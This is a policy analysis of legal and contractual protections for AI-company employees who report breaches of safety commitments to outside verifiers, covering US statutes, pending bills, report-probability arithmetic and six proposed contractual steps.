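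*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts similar ideas into treaty language. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts the development of AI much smarter than people. Article X covers employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and officials who report violations in good faith, along with family members at risk. Governments would have to protect them from dismissal, blacklisting, lawsuits and visa cancellation. Confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses would be void if they limited a protected report. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum.

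Under the draft, mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the treaty. Scher and colleagues included these protections because the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards have none, so an informant whose government retaliates has to rely on that country's own law.

A newer proposal, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), lists whistleblowers and interviews among the ways to find covert projects. For declared organisations, its methods include auditors, record-keeping and employee-monitoring software overseen by inspectors. The engineer works at a declared organisation, and such software could easily make her more afraid to report.

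### What companies can't provide

All of these proposals are meant mainly for governments. A government can outlaw retaliation, void a contract, let a dismissed worker stay in the country and admit someone fleeing another country. The signatories of the Joint Commitment can't do most of this. Each could promise not to sue or punish its own staff for talking to a verifier, but they can't add the verifier to California's list of protected recipients or issue a visa. They also can't make a reluctant member send staff to confidential meetings unless it has agreed to, and competition law limits how they could jointly punish it.

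Company policies have done little to fill the gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave five of eight companies a score of zero for AI-specific provisions, such as explicit protection for staff who report breaches of safety frameworks or public safety commitments.

Staff may not trust the channels that exist. A 2025 campaign post, *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, reported that many of the current and former insiders interviewed for it did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. At the time, five of the six companies the campaign targeted did not publish their policies. One company answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* SB 53 has since required large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel,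 so awareness may have improved, but it is harder for a law to make staff trust the channel.

### The chance that somebody reports

Suppose *k* people know about a breach, and each independently reports it with probability *p*. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The table gives the result for several group sizes. The values of *p* are illustrative because nobody has measured the real value at an AI developer. The last row uses 85, which is Baker and colleagues' count of the core contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4.

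| People who know | *p* = 0.2% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 5% | 23% |
| 12 | 2% | 11% | 46% |
| 20 | 4% | 18% | 64% |
| 85 | 16% | 57% | 99% |

When *p* is small, the chance of a report is close to *k* times *p*. Legal protection that doubled each person's willingness to report would therefore help about as much as doubling the number of people who know. A scheme would need about 350 people who know to have a 50% chance of a report if *p* is 0.2%, but only 14 if *p* is 5%.

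Insiders are therefore much better at exposing some breaches than others. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. A training run on that scale would be hard to hide from so many people. But only about a dozen people could report the lapse in the engineer's example.

The formula is also too optimistic, for three reasons.

**Colleagues share the same fears.** They read the same news, get similar legal advice and see the same person lose her job. Suppose each person's chance of reporting, *p*, averages 5% across companies, but is 10% at half of them and zero at the rest, where everyone is too frightened to speak. If 20 people know, the average chance of at least one report is 44%, compared with 64% if *p* were 5% everywhere. If all 20 would make the same decision, the chance falls to 5%. People may also stay silent because they assume someone else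 will speak, in which case *p* falls as the number who know, *k*, rises.

**Companies can limit who knows about a violation.** If *p* is 1%, cutting the group from 20 people to five reduces the chance of a report from 18% to 5%. Baker and colleagues expect that a violator might use a small, carefully vetted team, and they warn that automation could shrink teams further, a more pressing concern now that AI writes most of the leading developers' code. They suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would be potential whistleblowers.

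**The recipient may not believe the report.** If a verifier acts on only one in five true reports, a *p* of 5% has the same effect as a *p* of 1% would if it acted on all of them. With 20 people who know about the breach, the chance of catching it drops from 64% to 18%.

### What the engineer could lose

Ganz and Koch estimate that engineers at Anthropic earn a median of about $557,000 a year in total pay, with 44–57% of it in equity. That implies a typical engineer receives equity worth roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year, though the data are self-reported and the exact figures may be off.

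The threat of dismissal is unusually powerful because an engineer who loses her job usually also loses her unvested equity, and existing whistleblower statutes don't explicitly entitle her to recover it. Ganz and Koch think case law makes recovery likely, but she would have to go to court to find out.

If the insider thinks there is a one-in-four chance that reporting will cost her a year's pay, her expected loss is about $139,000, before any legal fees. She would bear nearly all of the cost of a report that mostly benefits the public.

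A foreign engineer has even more at stake. Many people who work at AI companies in the United States are not citizens, and someone whose visa depends on her job can lose the right to stay when her employer fires her. She may then have to leave the country before a court hears her case, and back pay awarded two years later would not undo the move.

A rival could soften the loss of her job and visa by offering her a new job and sponsoring a new visa. She might then be more willing to report to the rival than to the attorney general, even though the law protects only the latter report. The offer would also make it look as if the rival had bought her report.

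### Evidence on who reports, and to whom

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers, and 20–30% lost their jobs unjustly. The percentages are ranges because the facts of some cases are unclear.

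Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one to an outsider. Other research has found the same shift towards outside reporting. An external verifier will therefore often hear from people who have already complained internally, so the company may be able to guess who they are.

At least 43% feared retaliation, at least 47% faced social pressure, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. Legal protection mainly addresses the fear of retaliation. Even a well-protected insider has little reason to report to a verifier she expects to do nothing.

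Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample includes only people who reported successfully, most of them famous. It therefore can't show how many others knew and stayed silent, the number needed to estimate *p*. Only 13% of the sample sought anonymity, which probably understates how many people want it.

Even successful whistleblowing can be slow. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. But in the 19 cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the median duration was three years. A six-week lapse would usually end before anyone outside heard about it, so a scheme would have to rely on insiders more to deter such lapses than to stop them.

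A laboratory experiment tested the effect of protection more directly. In *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018), some participants could report misconduct and others, acting as prosecutors, chose whether to investigate. Protection led to more reports, but some of the extra reports had no merit, which gave prosecutors less reason to investigate and weakened the effect on deterrence.

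According to the abstract of the 2017 version, *Whistle-Blower Protection*, easily obtained "belief-based" protection increased both truthful and fraudulent reports, while a stricter "fact-based" standard reduced the problem.

Most of the American statutes that could help the engineer use something closer to the belief-based standard, because they require her to have had reasonable cause for her belief. A stricter standard would discourage some liars, but it might also discourage her from telling the auditor about the false statement, because she can't prove it. The experiment is good evidence that protection has both effects, but much weaker evidence of how large they would be at an AI company, where people risk their careers rather than just their winnings from a game.

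Neither study compares how willing people are to report to a regulator, an auditor or a rival. AIWI has worked with Coventry University to develop a survey of insiders at frontier developers, which could help fill this gap if it asks about specific recipients.

### False and planted reports

A developer can gain a lot if an investigation delays a competitor or frightens away its customers. The developer could encourage a new recruit to exaggerate what happened at her last job, or send the verifier an anonymous tip. Honest insiders also make mistakes, such as when an engineer sees that a control was off but doesn't know that a replacement was running.

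Suppose a verifier carries out 1,000 reviews of AI companies, 50 of which involve a real breach. If twenty people know about each breach and each has a 1% chance (*p*) of reporting it, about 18% of the breaches lead to a report, which makes nine true reports. If someone also makes a false report in 4% of the other 950 reviews, there are 38 false reports, and only 19% of the accused companies actually broke their promise.

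If the verifier punished every company that an insider accused, it would be wrong about four times out of five. Suppose it first checks the logs, and the check confirms 80% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones. That leaves about seven true reports and two false ones, so 79% of the confirmed accusations are correct. The percentages are invented, but whenever breaches are rare, false reports can far outnumber true ones even if the rate of false reporting is low.

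Better protection can make an accusation more believable. If it raised *p* to 5%, there would be 32 true reports, and 46% of all accusations would be correct before the check. If false reports also doubled, which the experiment suggests is possible, only 30% would be correct.

Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they lead to penalties. If they regularly do, a company can expect punishment whether or not it keeps its promises, so it has less reason to keep them. Existing offices already receive many unhelpful tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. A tip can help an investigation without earning an award, so these figures exaggerate how many tips are useless, but they show how much sorting a popular scheme may need.

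Confidential meetings would make it harder for a rival to plant a report than an anonymous web form would, because the verifier could more easily check that the person works for the company and knows what someone in her role should know. Neither would stop a real employee from lying. Baker and colleagues suggest that any scheme offering rewards pay only when someone can independently confirm the allegation.

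They also describe how a verifier could respond to suggestive but inconclusive evidence. It could ask the company to explain, then investigate the suspicious activity more closely, then use more intrusive methods. In an extreme case, it could demand that the company switch off some of its computers during the investigation. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, credible information can also lead to an inspection, but only if the governing council agrees by consensus.

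The need to corroborate reports is another reason to send them to an auditor rather than a rival. A rival with no right to demand the logs would usually have to ignore the accusation or act on it without checking it.

### What the other companies can learn from silence

Suppose the other signatories think there is a 5% chance that the engineer's company has broken its promise, and then nobody reports a breach. If 20 people would have known about one and protection is so weak that *p* is 0.2%, the signatories should barely lower their estimate, to 4.8%. They should lower it to 4.1% if *p* is 1%, and to 1.9% if *p* is 5%.

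Silence is more informative about breaches that would involve many people. If a secret training run needed as many people as OpenAI listed for GPT-4, and *p* were 1%, silence would reduce a 5% suspicion to about 0.3%. This calculation still assumes that people decide independently and that they all know the project breaks the rules. A company could undermine the second assumption fairly easily by telling most of the team that it had permission.

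The other companies also need to know whether employees had a realistic chance to speak. If relevant staff regularly met the verifier in private and raised no concerns, that is some evidence that the company kept its promises. If writing to an auditor would have put their jobs at risk, their silence could just as easily mean that they were afraid. A company that keeps its promises therefore has a selfish reason to protect people who report, because without that protection its rivals can't tell whether its employees are silent because they have nothing to report or because they have something to hide.

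## Writing protection into a verification scheme and into statute

The Joint Commitment's signatories can take six contractual steps without waiting for legislators. These would make it much safer for the engineer to tell their verifier about the missing six weeks, although some gaps would still need a statute.

### Six steps the companies can take now

#### 1. Name the verifier in company policy

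The policy should say that staff, contractors and former workers may report a suspected breach of a safety commitment to the verifier without being asked and without telling a manager first. In Britain, this wording brings the report under section 43C(2). In the EU, Article 8(5) lets the verifier run the company's official reporting channel.

American statutes have no equivalent, but the policy still helps in the United States. Boeing could fire the two auditors in *Tides* for breaking its rule on contact with the media. A company that has invited staff to write to its verifier can't easily call that misconduct, so it loses its most obvious "independent" reason for dismissing them.

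A company can weaken this protection by changing its policy. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court let an employer end an open-ended job-security policy after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice, and without interfering with vested benefits. The scheme should therefore require companies to give several months' notice of any change and to keep applying the old policy to reports about events before the change.

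If the company narrowed its policy, other members could see the failure in the wording. They should also worry if the company has thousands of employees and the verifier receives no reports from them for a year. An anonymous staff survey would help show whether employees had nothing to report or had never heard of the channel.

#### 2. Consent to the disclosure and promise not to sue

The owner's consent defeats a trade-secret claim, but the owner should specify exactly what staff may disclose. A sensible list would include which control failed and when, what the company told the verifier, and which system holds the evidence. It would exclude model weights, source code, training data and customers' data. Logs are a harder case, and the simplest rule is for staff to identify them and the verifier to collect them.

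The promise not to sue should cover contract and conversion claims as well as trade secret claims, because the order to return the documents in *Unum* rested on conversion. It should also override any confidentiality agreement the employee signs later, especially one in a severance agreement.

The promise binds only the company that makes it. A cloud provider whose technology appears in the logs could still sue, and so could the employer if it claimed she had gone beyond the list. A threatening letter may silence her colleagues even if no lawsuit follows. Members should have to send the verifier a copy of every legal threat they make against someone who used the channel. Even one threat would be a warning that the promise isn't working.

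#### 3. Make a promise against retaliation that employees can enforce

Each company should put its promise of protection in a signed agreement with each worker, or give workers an express right to enforce its contract with the verifier, because a sentence in an ethics code is not enough.

Most disputes will be about the employer's motive. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections played no part in the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, so the contract should specify in advance what each side must prove.

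A statute could copy California's two-step test and add a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes this presumption as an amendment to the federal bill of the same name. California already has a similar rule.

The promise also has to mention equity. Suppose an engineer earns $557,000 a year, the median that Ganz and Koch estimate for Anthropic, and 44–57% of that is equity. If the company fires her, she is out of work for a year, and she forfeits three years of unvested shares, she loses roughly $1.05–1.19 million. Double back pay based only on her salary would replace 40–60% of that loss.

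An engineer on a work visa needs different protection, because a company generally can't keep sponsoring someone it no longer employs. The company could promise to keep her on paid leave until an independent person decides the dispute.

Finally, the contract should let the whistleblower choose between court and arbitration. Many American employment contracts require private arbitration, which could keep other employees and other members of the scheme from learning that a company had broken its promise.

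Even a well-drafted promise leaves an insider to bring the case herself. To check whether the promise is working, the verifier could contact everyone who used the channel after three, six and twelve months and ask about their job, pay, equity and visa. If these people leave the company much more often than similar colleagues, something is probably wrong, though the pattern would take time to appear with so few reports.

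#### 4. Have lawyers receive the reports

If the engineer first reports a suspected violation of law to a lawyer in confidence, the trade-secret immunity covers her even if her employer later disputes that it consented.

A lawyer who represents the engineer must keep her confidences and can advise her before anything reaches the verifier, but a lawyer who represents the verifier owes those duties to the verifier, which the engineer's employer may be paying. The scheme should therefore pay for independent lawyers from a common fund and let insiders choose among them.

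Consulting a lawyer doesn't protect an insider's job, because California's recipient lists don't include lawyers. Few lawyers can interpret monitoring logs, but AIWI's Third Opinion service could help, according to Gitau and colleagues. It lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

The scheme should track how long insiders wait for advice and how often lawyers turn them away. Frequent refusals might mean the law firms already represent AI companies.

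#### 5. Relay the report to a named public authority

The scheme should name the authority in advance. For the California engineer, the obvious choice is the state attorney general. Her lawyer should file the report with that office on her behalf the same day the verifier receives it, so that it is plainly her own report to a listed recipient.

If the verifier only forwarded the report later, her protection would be less certain, because she would have to argue that an indirect report counts. The police dispatcher in Illinois lost on a similar argument. The verifier should still have to send the authority its own assessment by a fixed deadline, even if it thinks she is mistaken. The authority will notice if the assessment never arrives, because it already has the lawyer's copy of the report.

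The authority may be unable to act if nobody has broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a catastrophic risk in that situation. Companies may also refuse to join a scheme that sends every staff complaint to a prosecutor. They might accept one that forwards only suspected violations of law, but staff who reported broken commitments that violated no law would then have only the contract to protect them.

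#### 6. Give rivals a finding and no evidence

Rivals should get the same kind of short finding that reduces the competition-law risk: that a control was off, roughly how long it was off, and whether the company has fixed it. The engineer then never has to contact a competitor.

Even a short finding could expose the insider who reported the lapse, since only about a dozen people knew about it. The verifier can reduce this risk by publishing findings about every member on a fixed schedule, including those that kept their commitments. It should base each finding on records it has checked itself, so that the finding looks like the result of an ordinary audit.

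Rivals also have to trust a conclusion they can't check. If they start asking for the logs, they have probably stopped trusting the verifier, and if they quote details that weren't in the finding, someone has leaked them.

### The engineer's case under all six steps

Suppose her employer adopted all six steps in January 2027. When she discovers the lapse that spring, she calls one of the scheme's lawyers. The lawyer distinguishes what she saw in the logs from what her colleague told her about the auditor, and advises her to leave the logs where they are.

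The lawyer then sends the same two paragraphs to the verifier and the state attorney general, naming SB 53 as a law the company may have broken. The verifier asks the company for four months of logs to avoid revealing which six weeks it is investigating. It finds the gap, compares it with the company's earlier assurance and asks for an explanation. The other signatories eventually receive a one-sentence finding.

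If the logs show that a replacement control was running, the signatories receive no report of a breach. The engineer is still protected as long as her belief was reasonable.

If the company fires her anyway, she has a contract claim for using the channel and a statutory claim for reporting to the attorney general. If there had been no scheme and she had written only to the auditor, she would probably have had neither claim.

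The table compares her contract claim with her claims under California law and under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the federal bill described below.

| Question | Contract | California law | Federal bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it protect a report to the verifier? | Yes | No | Arguable |
| Does it cover a broken promise that broke no law? | Yes | Only if SB 53's catastrophic-risk test applies | Only if the company failed to respond appropriately to a serious danger |
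| Can she get her job back? | Unlikely | Possibly | Yes |
| How much lost pay can she recover? | Her loss, or what the contract provides | Her loss | Twice her back pay, plus other damages |
| Does it cover unvested equity? | Yes, if the contract says so | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Does the company pay her legal fees if she wins? | Only if the contract says so | Yes | Yes |
| Can the company insist on arbitration? | Not if it has waived the right | Possibly, if she signed an agreement | No |

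The contract's main advantage is that it can cover any broken commitment, even if breaking it is legal. Its remedies are weaker because courts seldom order a company to rehire a worker for breach of contract, and they normally compensate only financial loss. In *Foley v. Interactive Data* (1988), a manager said his employer had fired him after he warned it that the FBI was investigating his new supervisor for embezzlement. The California Supreme Court let him sue for breach of an implied contract, but not for the wider damages available in a personal-injury case.

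California's statutes give an insider more ways to recover but do little to punish the company. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the state penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, against up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A contract could set a larger sum, though a court may refuse to enforce it if it looks like a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the insider's loss.

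### If the verifier's own staff speak up

The relay can fail even if the engineer has done everything right. Suppose a reviewer at the verification firm reads her report and wants to confirm it to the attorney general, but a partner at the firm drops the matter to keep the client. The reviewer must then decide whether to go to the authorities herself.

SB 53 would not protect her for making a report or, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, even for taking part in a government investigation.

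If the reviewer works in California, the older section 1102.5 may protect her from retaliation by her own firm. In *Cardenas v. Fanaian* (2015), a state appeals court applied the section to a dental worker who had told the police that a colleague might have stolen her ring. The section can therefore protect a worker who reports lawbreaking by someone other than her employer. The reviewer would still need to suspect a violation of law. The section also would not stop the AI developer from demanding her removal from the audit or ending the firm's access.

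Gitau and colleagues identify the same problem in the federal bill, which protects people only from those who pay them for work. Many outside evaluators test models under unpaid partnerships with a developer. They may discover that the developer reported its results selectively or designed a test to understate what a model can do, but they are not its employees or contractors.

Their proposed amendment would protect anyone a developer has given access to a non-public AI system, or to safety information, under a written agreement. It would also ban retaliation by any organisation that can influence that person's work through a contract. Congress has widened whistleblower laws in this way before. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary. Congress then extended the law to subsidiaries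 in 2010.

Until the law changes, the scheme can provide some of the missing protection by contract. The verification firm should promise not to punish staff who report to the named authority, and each developer should promise not to respond to such reports by seeking the removal of those staff or cutting off the firm's access.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill as S. 1792 in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the House version, H.R. 3460, on 15 May, and it went to the Education and Workforce Committee, according to Congress.wiki.

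It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers information they give to:

- the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General;
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- any member or committee of Congress;
- a person at the employer with supervisory authority over them;
- another individual "working for the employer" whom they reasonably believe can investigate, discover or end the misconduct, or take other action to address it.

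The bill doesn't name private verifiers, industry forums or rival developers. The engineer could argue that an auditor falls under the last item, and she would have a better case than under Sarbanes-Oxley. She would need only a reasonable belief that the auditor had the necessary authority, and the auditor's refusal to approve the company's controls could count as "other action". The company would reply, as before, that an independent auditor does not work for it.

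A state attorney general may qualify, because the bill refers to "a" law enforcement agency, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley requires a federal one. Gitau and colleagues recommend expressly naming state regulators and attorneys general, which would remove the doubt.

The bill covers violations of federal law and failures "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues want to delete the words about responding because those words give the employer a ready-made defence. In the engineer's case, the company could say it responded appropriately by switching the control back on. They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws, since as written it might not cover a breach of SB 53 that broke no federal law and created no serious danger.

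A worker would complain to the Labor Department first and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. The bill allows years to bring the court case, but the complaint follows the procedures of the aviation whistleblower law, which gives workers only 90 days to file. Unless Congress clarifies the deadline, an engineer who relied on the longer period could lose her claim.

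In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Writing in August, Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also noted that the Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower protections. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

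### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would create licensed verifiers without protecting the employees who talk to them. Obernolte introduced it with Representative Lori Trahan and others. It turns part of the Great American AI Act into a separate bill, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of outside check. A large developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its published safety framework. One with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are adequate.

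Several of its provisions would make an insider's report to a verifier more useful:

- The verifier can demand access to records, systems and personnel, so it could interview the engineer and obtain the logs.
- If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the verifier must tell the government and the developer within seven days.
- It may refer violations of the verification rules to the US Attorney General and to state attorneys general who have opted in.
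- It must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

But the July text has no clause against retaliation. If the company fired the engineer for answering the verifier's questions, the Attorney General might argue that it had obstructed access to personnel, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The engineer would have no claim of her own under the bill.

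The bill gives licensed verifiers immunity only from claims for losses that result when a catastrophic risk materialises. This would not help a reviewer whose firm dismissed her, and it might not protect the firm if a developer sued it for breach of confidence.

The bill also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially to the Commerce Department. An employee could presumably use this channel, but the bill defines these incidents as events such as stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, so a switched-off control does not by itself qualify.

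#### What it would do to state law

The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning third-party auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targets laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

California's ban on retaliation might survive, because the clause concerns disclosures by developers, not by their employees. But SB 53 protects employees who report violations of the act itself. If federal law displaced the act's transparency duties, developers would have little left to violate, and employees might have to rely on the catastrophic-risk test, which is harder to meet.

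Section 1102.5 should be safer, because the bill preserves general laws that don't target AI developers. It would also cover more, since the bill would require developers to follow their published safety frameworks under federal law. If the engineer's control was in that framework, she could report the lapse to a government agency as a violation of federal law.

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August one of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The sponsors revised the FRONTIER Act in November, so employees should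 check the newer version for a retaliation clause before relying on the July text.

### The FTC Whistleblower Act and other proposals

A bill introduced on 9 October 2026 would protect current and former employees who report violations of consumer protection or antitrust law to the FTC, and would create incentives for them to report (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026).

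The bill could help the engineer if her employer had told customers that the control was running, because the FTC polices deceptive claims. It could also cover someone who discovered that a verification scheme was hiding a careless but non-criminal exchange of information. The existing antitrust whistleblower law may not protect that person. But the bill's sponsors describe protection for disclosures to the FTC, not to a company's auditor.

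Other proposals include the MONITOR Act, a draft SAFE AI Act and California's November 2026 proposals for independent monitors at AI labs. Giving a monitor access to staff does not by itself protect them. Employees need a clause that forbids retaliation and names the monitor as a recipient of reports, or at least one that protects people who cooperate with the monitor.

### A minimal amendment

Congress could cover verifiers by adding one item and one definition to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act:

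> (D) a certified verifier, if the covered individual provides the information in confidence.
>
> "Certified verifier" means a person whom a federal or state agency has approved to assess the safety practices of AI developers. It excludes AI developers and any body that they control.

This approach resembles the California law that lets hospital workers report to accreditors. The approach would not cover reports to rivals or most industry forums. The engineer would no longer have to argue over whether an auditor "works for" her employer.

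The FRONTIER Act's licences could provide the certification, but not soon. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. The auditors that the signatories agreed to hire by the end of 2026 would need a quicker form of approval.

The amendment would also not change the kinds of wrongdoing the bill covers, so it would still not protect an insider who reported a broken promise that violated no federal law and endangered nobody. Congress could fix this by adding false statements to a certified verifier to the list of reportable violations. That would cover the worst part of the engineer's case without making every voluntary commitment legally binding.

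A third change, which Ganz and Koch recommend, would explicitly protect "duty speech", meaning reports a worker makes as part of her normal duties. Employers sometimes argue that such reports don't make her a whistleblower. The change would help safety staff in particular, because an engineer who maintains a monitoring system and briefs auditors about it would need that protection.

Two of the changes that Gitau and colleagues propose could together protect some reports to verifiers, even though neither names verifiers as recipients. One would protect outside evaluators who report to the government, and the other would protect anyone who lawfully helps a protected person make a report. An engineer who gave an evaluator facts to pass to the Attorney General could argue that she was helping it make a report, but she could not argue this if the evaluator kept the facts to itself.

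States could act sooner than Congress. If California did, it would be wise to add approved safety inspectors in every industry to the recipients listed in section 1102.5. A rule written only for AI auditors would be easier to challenge if the FRONTIER Act passed, because a company could call it a new obligation concerning third-party auditing.

### Should the law protect reports to verifiers?

The main argument for adding verifiers is that the public authorities already on the list have limited powers and expertise. The Institute for Law & AI says that California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The office and the attorney general need specialist help to evaluate what they receive. A verifier already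 knows the company's systems and can ask for the logs the same day.

Legislators could instead give the authorities more expertise and power. Ganz and Koch favour this, and their list of recommended recipients doesn't include private verifiers. This approach would be better for cases that need a subpoena or a penalty, since private firms can't issue subpoenas or impose penalties. But hiring experts takes time, and an agency would still have trouble acting on a broken promise that violated no law. Congress could also strengthen the agencies and protect reports to verifiers.

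The objections concern trade secrets, dangerous information and the verifier's independence.

LawAI worried that protecting every disclosure could enable industrial espionage, because a company could obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring its staff. A verifier doesn't build models, but its reviewers may see several developers' secrets and later work for one of those developers. Licensing rules could require a waiting period before reviewers take such jobs.

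The federal bill already has another safeguard, because it protects only a "lawful act". An employee who sent a verifier the company's model weights without permission could hardly claim to have acted lawfully. But the requirement could also exclude honest employees who reveal trade secrets to a private verifier, since the trade-secret immunity doesn't cover those disclosures. Congress should either extend the immunity to short confidential reports to verifiers or make clear that the amendment covers such reports.

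**Dangerous information.** A detailed report on how a safeguard fails could help someone defeat it, and a verifier that held such reports about several companies would attract hackers. The engineer can avoid most of this danger by reporting only what failed and where the evidence is. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could restrict copying and require compliance auditors to review sensitive material on the company's premises, so the details could stay there.

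**Captured verifiers.** A verifier that depends on a developer for its income may ignore a report or warn the developer about it. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, argues for a competitive market in which the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves unreliable. The FRONTIER Act, which follows this model, would let a verifier keep its licence after a developer's safeguards failed if the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give verifiers a strong reason to record insiders' warnings and follow them up.

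Competition could also make capture worse, because developers would choose the verifier and might prefer a lenient one. If the government revokes a verifier's licence after a disaster, that does little to help an engineer whose report the verifier disclosed to her employer months earlier. These risks are a good reason to require a relay and to let employees go straight to the authorities, but not to deny protection to employees who tell the verifier, because they would then suffer for its disloyalty.

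All three objections apply with much more force to rivals, so legislators can add certified verifiers without accepting the case for adding competitors.

### Protection for going public

AIWI's advice on public disclosure is inconsistent. The July 2026 guide by Ganz and Koch opposes protecting public disclosure in the United States, solely because there is no precedent for it. Yet the guide accepts that international best practice protects it in grave cases.

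In the same month, Ganz and Koch also signed the amendments by Gitau and colleagues. These recommend protecting public disclosure when an earlier report has failed, when the danger is imminent and serious, or when the usual channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment of evidence. The conditions closely resemble those in Article 15 of the EU's whistleblower directive, except that an internal report that nobody acted on would satisfy the first.

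The proposal would exclude classified information. Its supporters argue that the current bill forces workers to choose between using official channels that may not work and losing all protection. They also present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, reasoning that companies could innovate freely if insiders could warn the public about risks that appeared.

The lack of American precedent is a reason to expect resistance, but it doesn't show that the protection would do harm. The provision most open to abuse is the one protecting anyone who reasonably fears retaliation, because many employees could have that fear even when a regulator was ready to act.

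A protected, confidential route to a verifier would help the engineer more than a right to go public, because she wants someone to check the logs and correct the audit, which a newspaper can't do. The right to go public would matter more if the verifier and the attorney general both ignored her.
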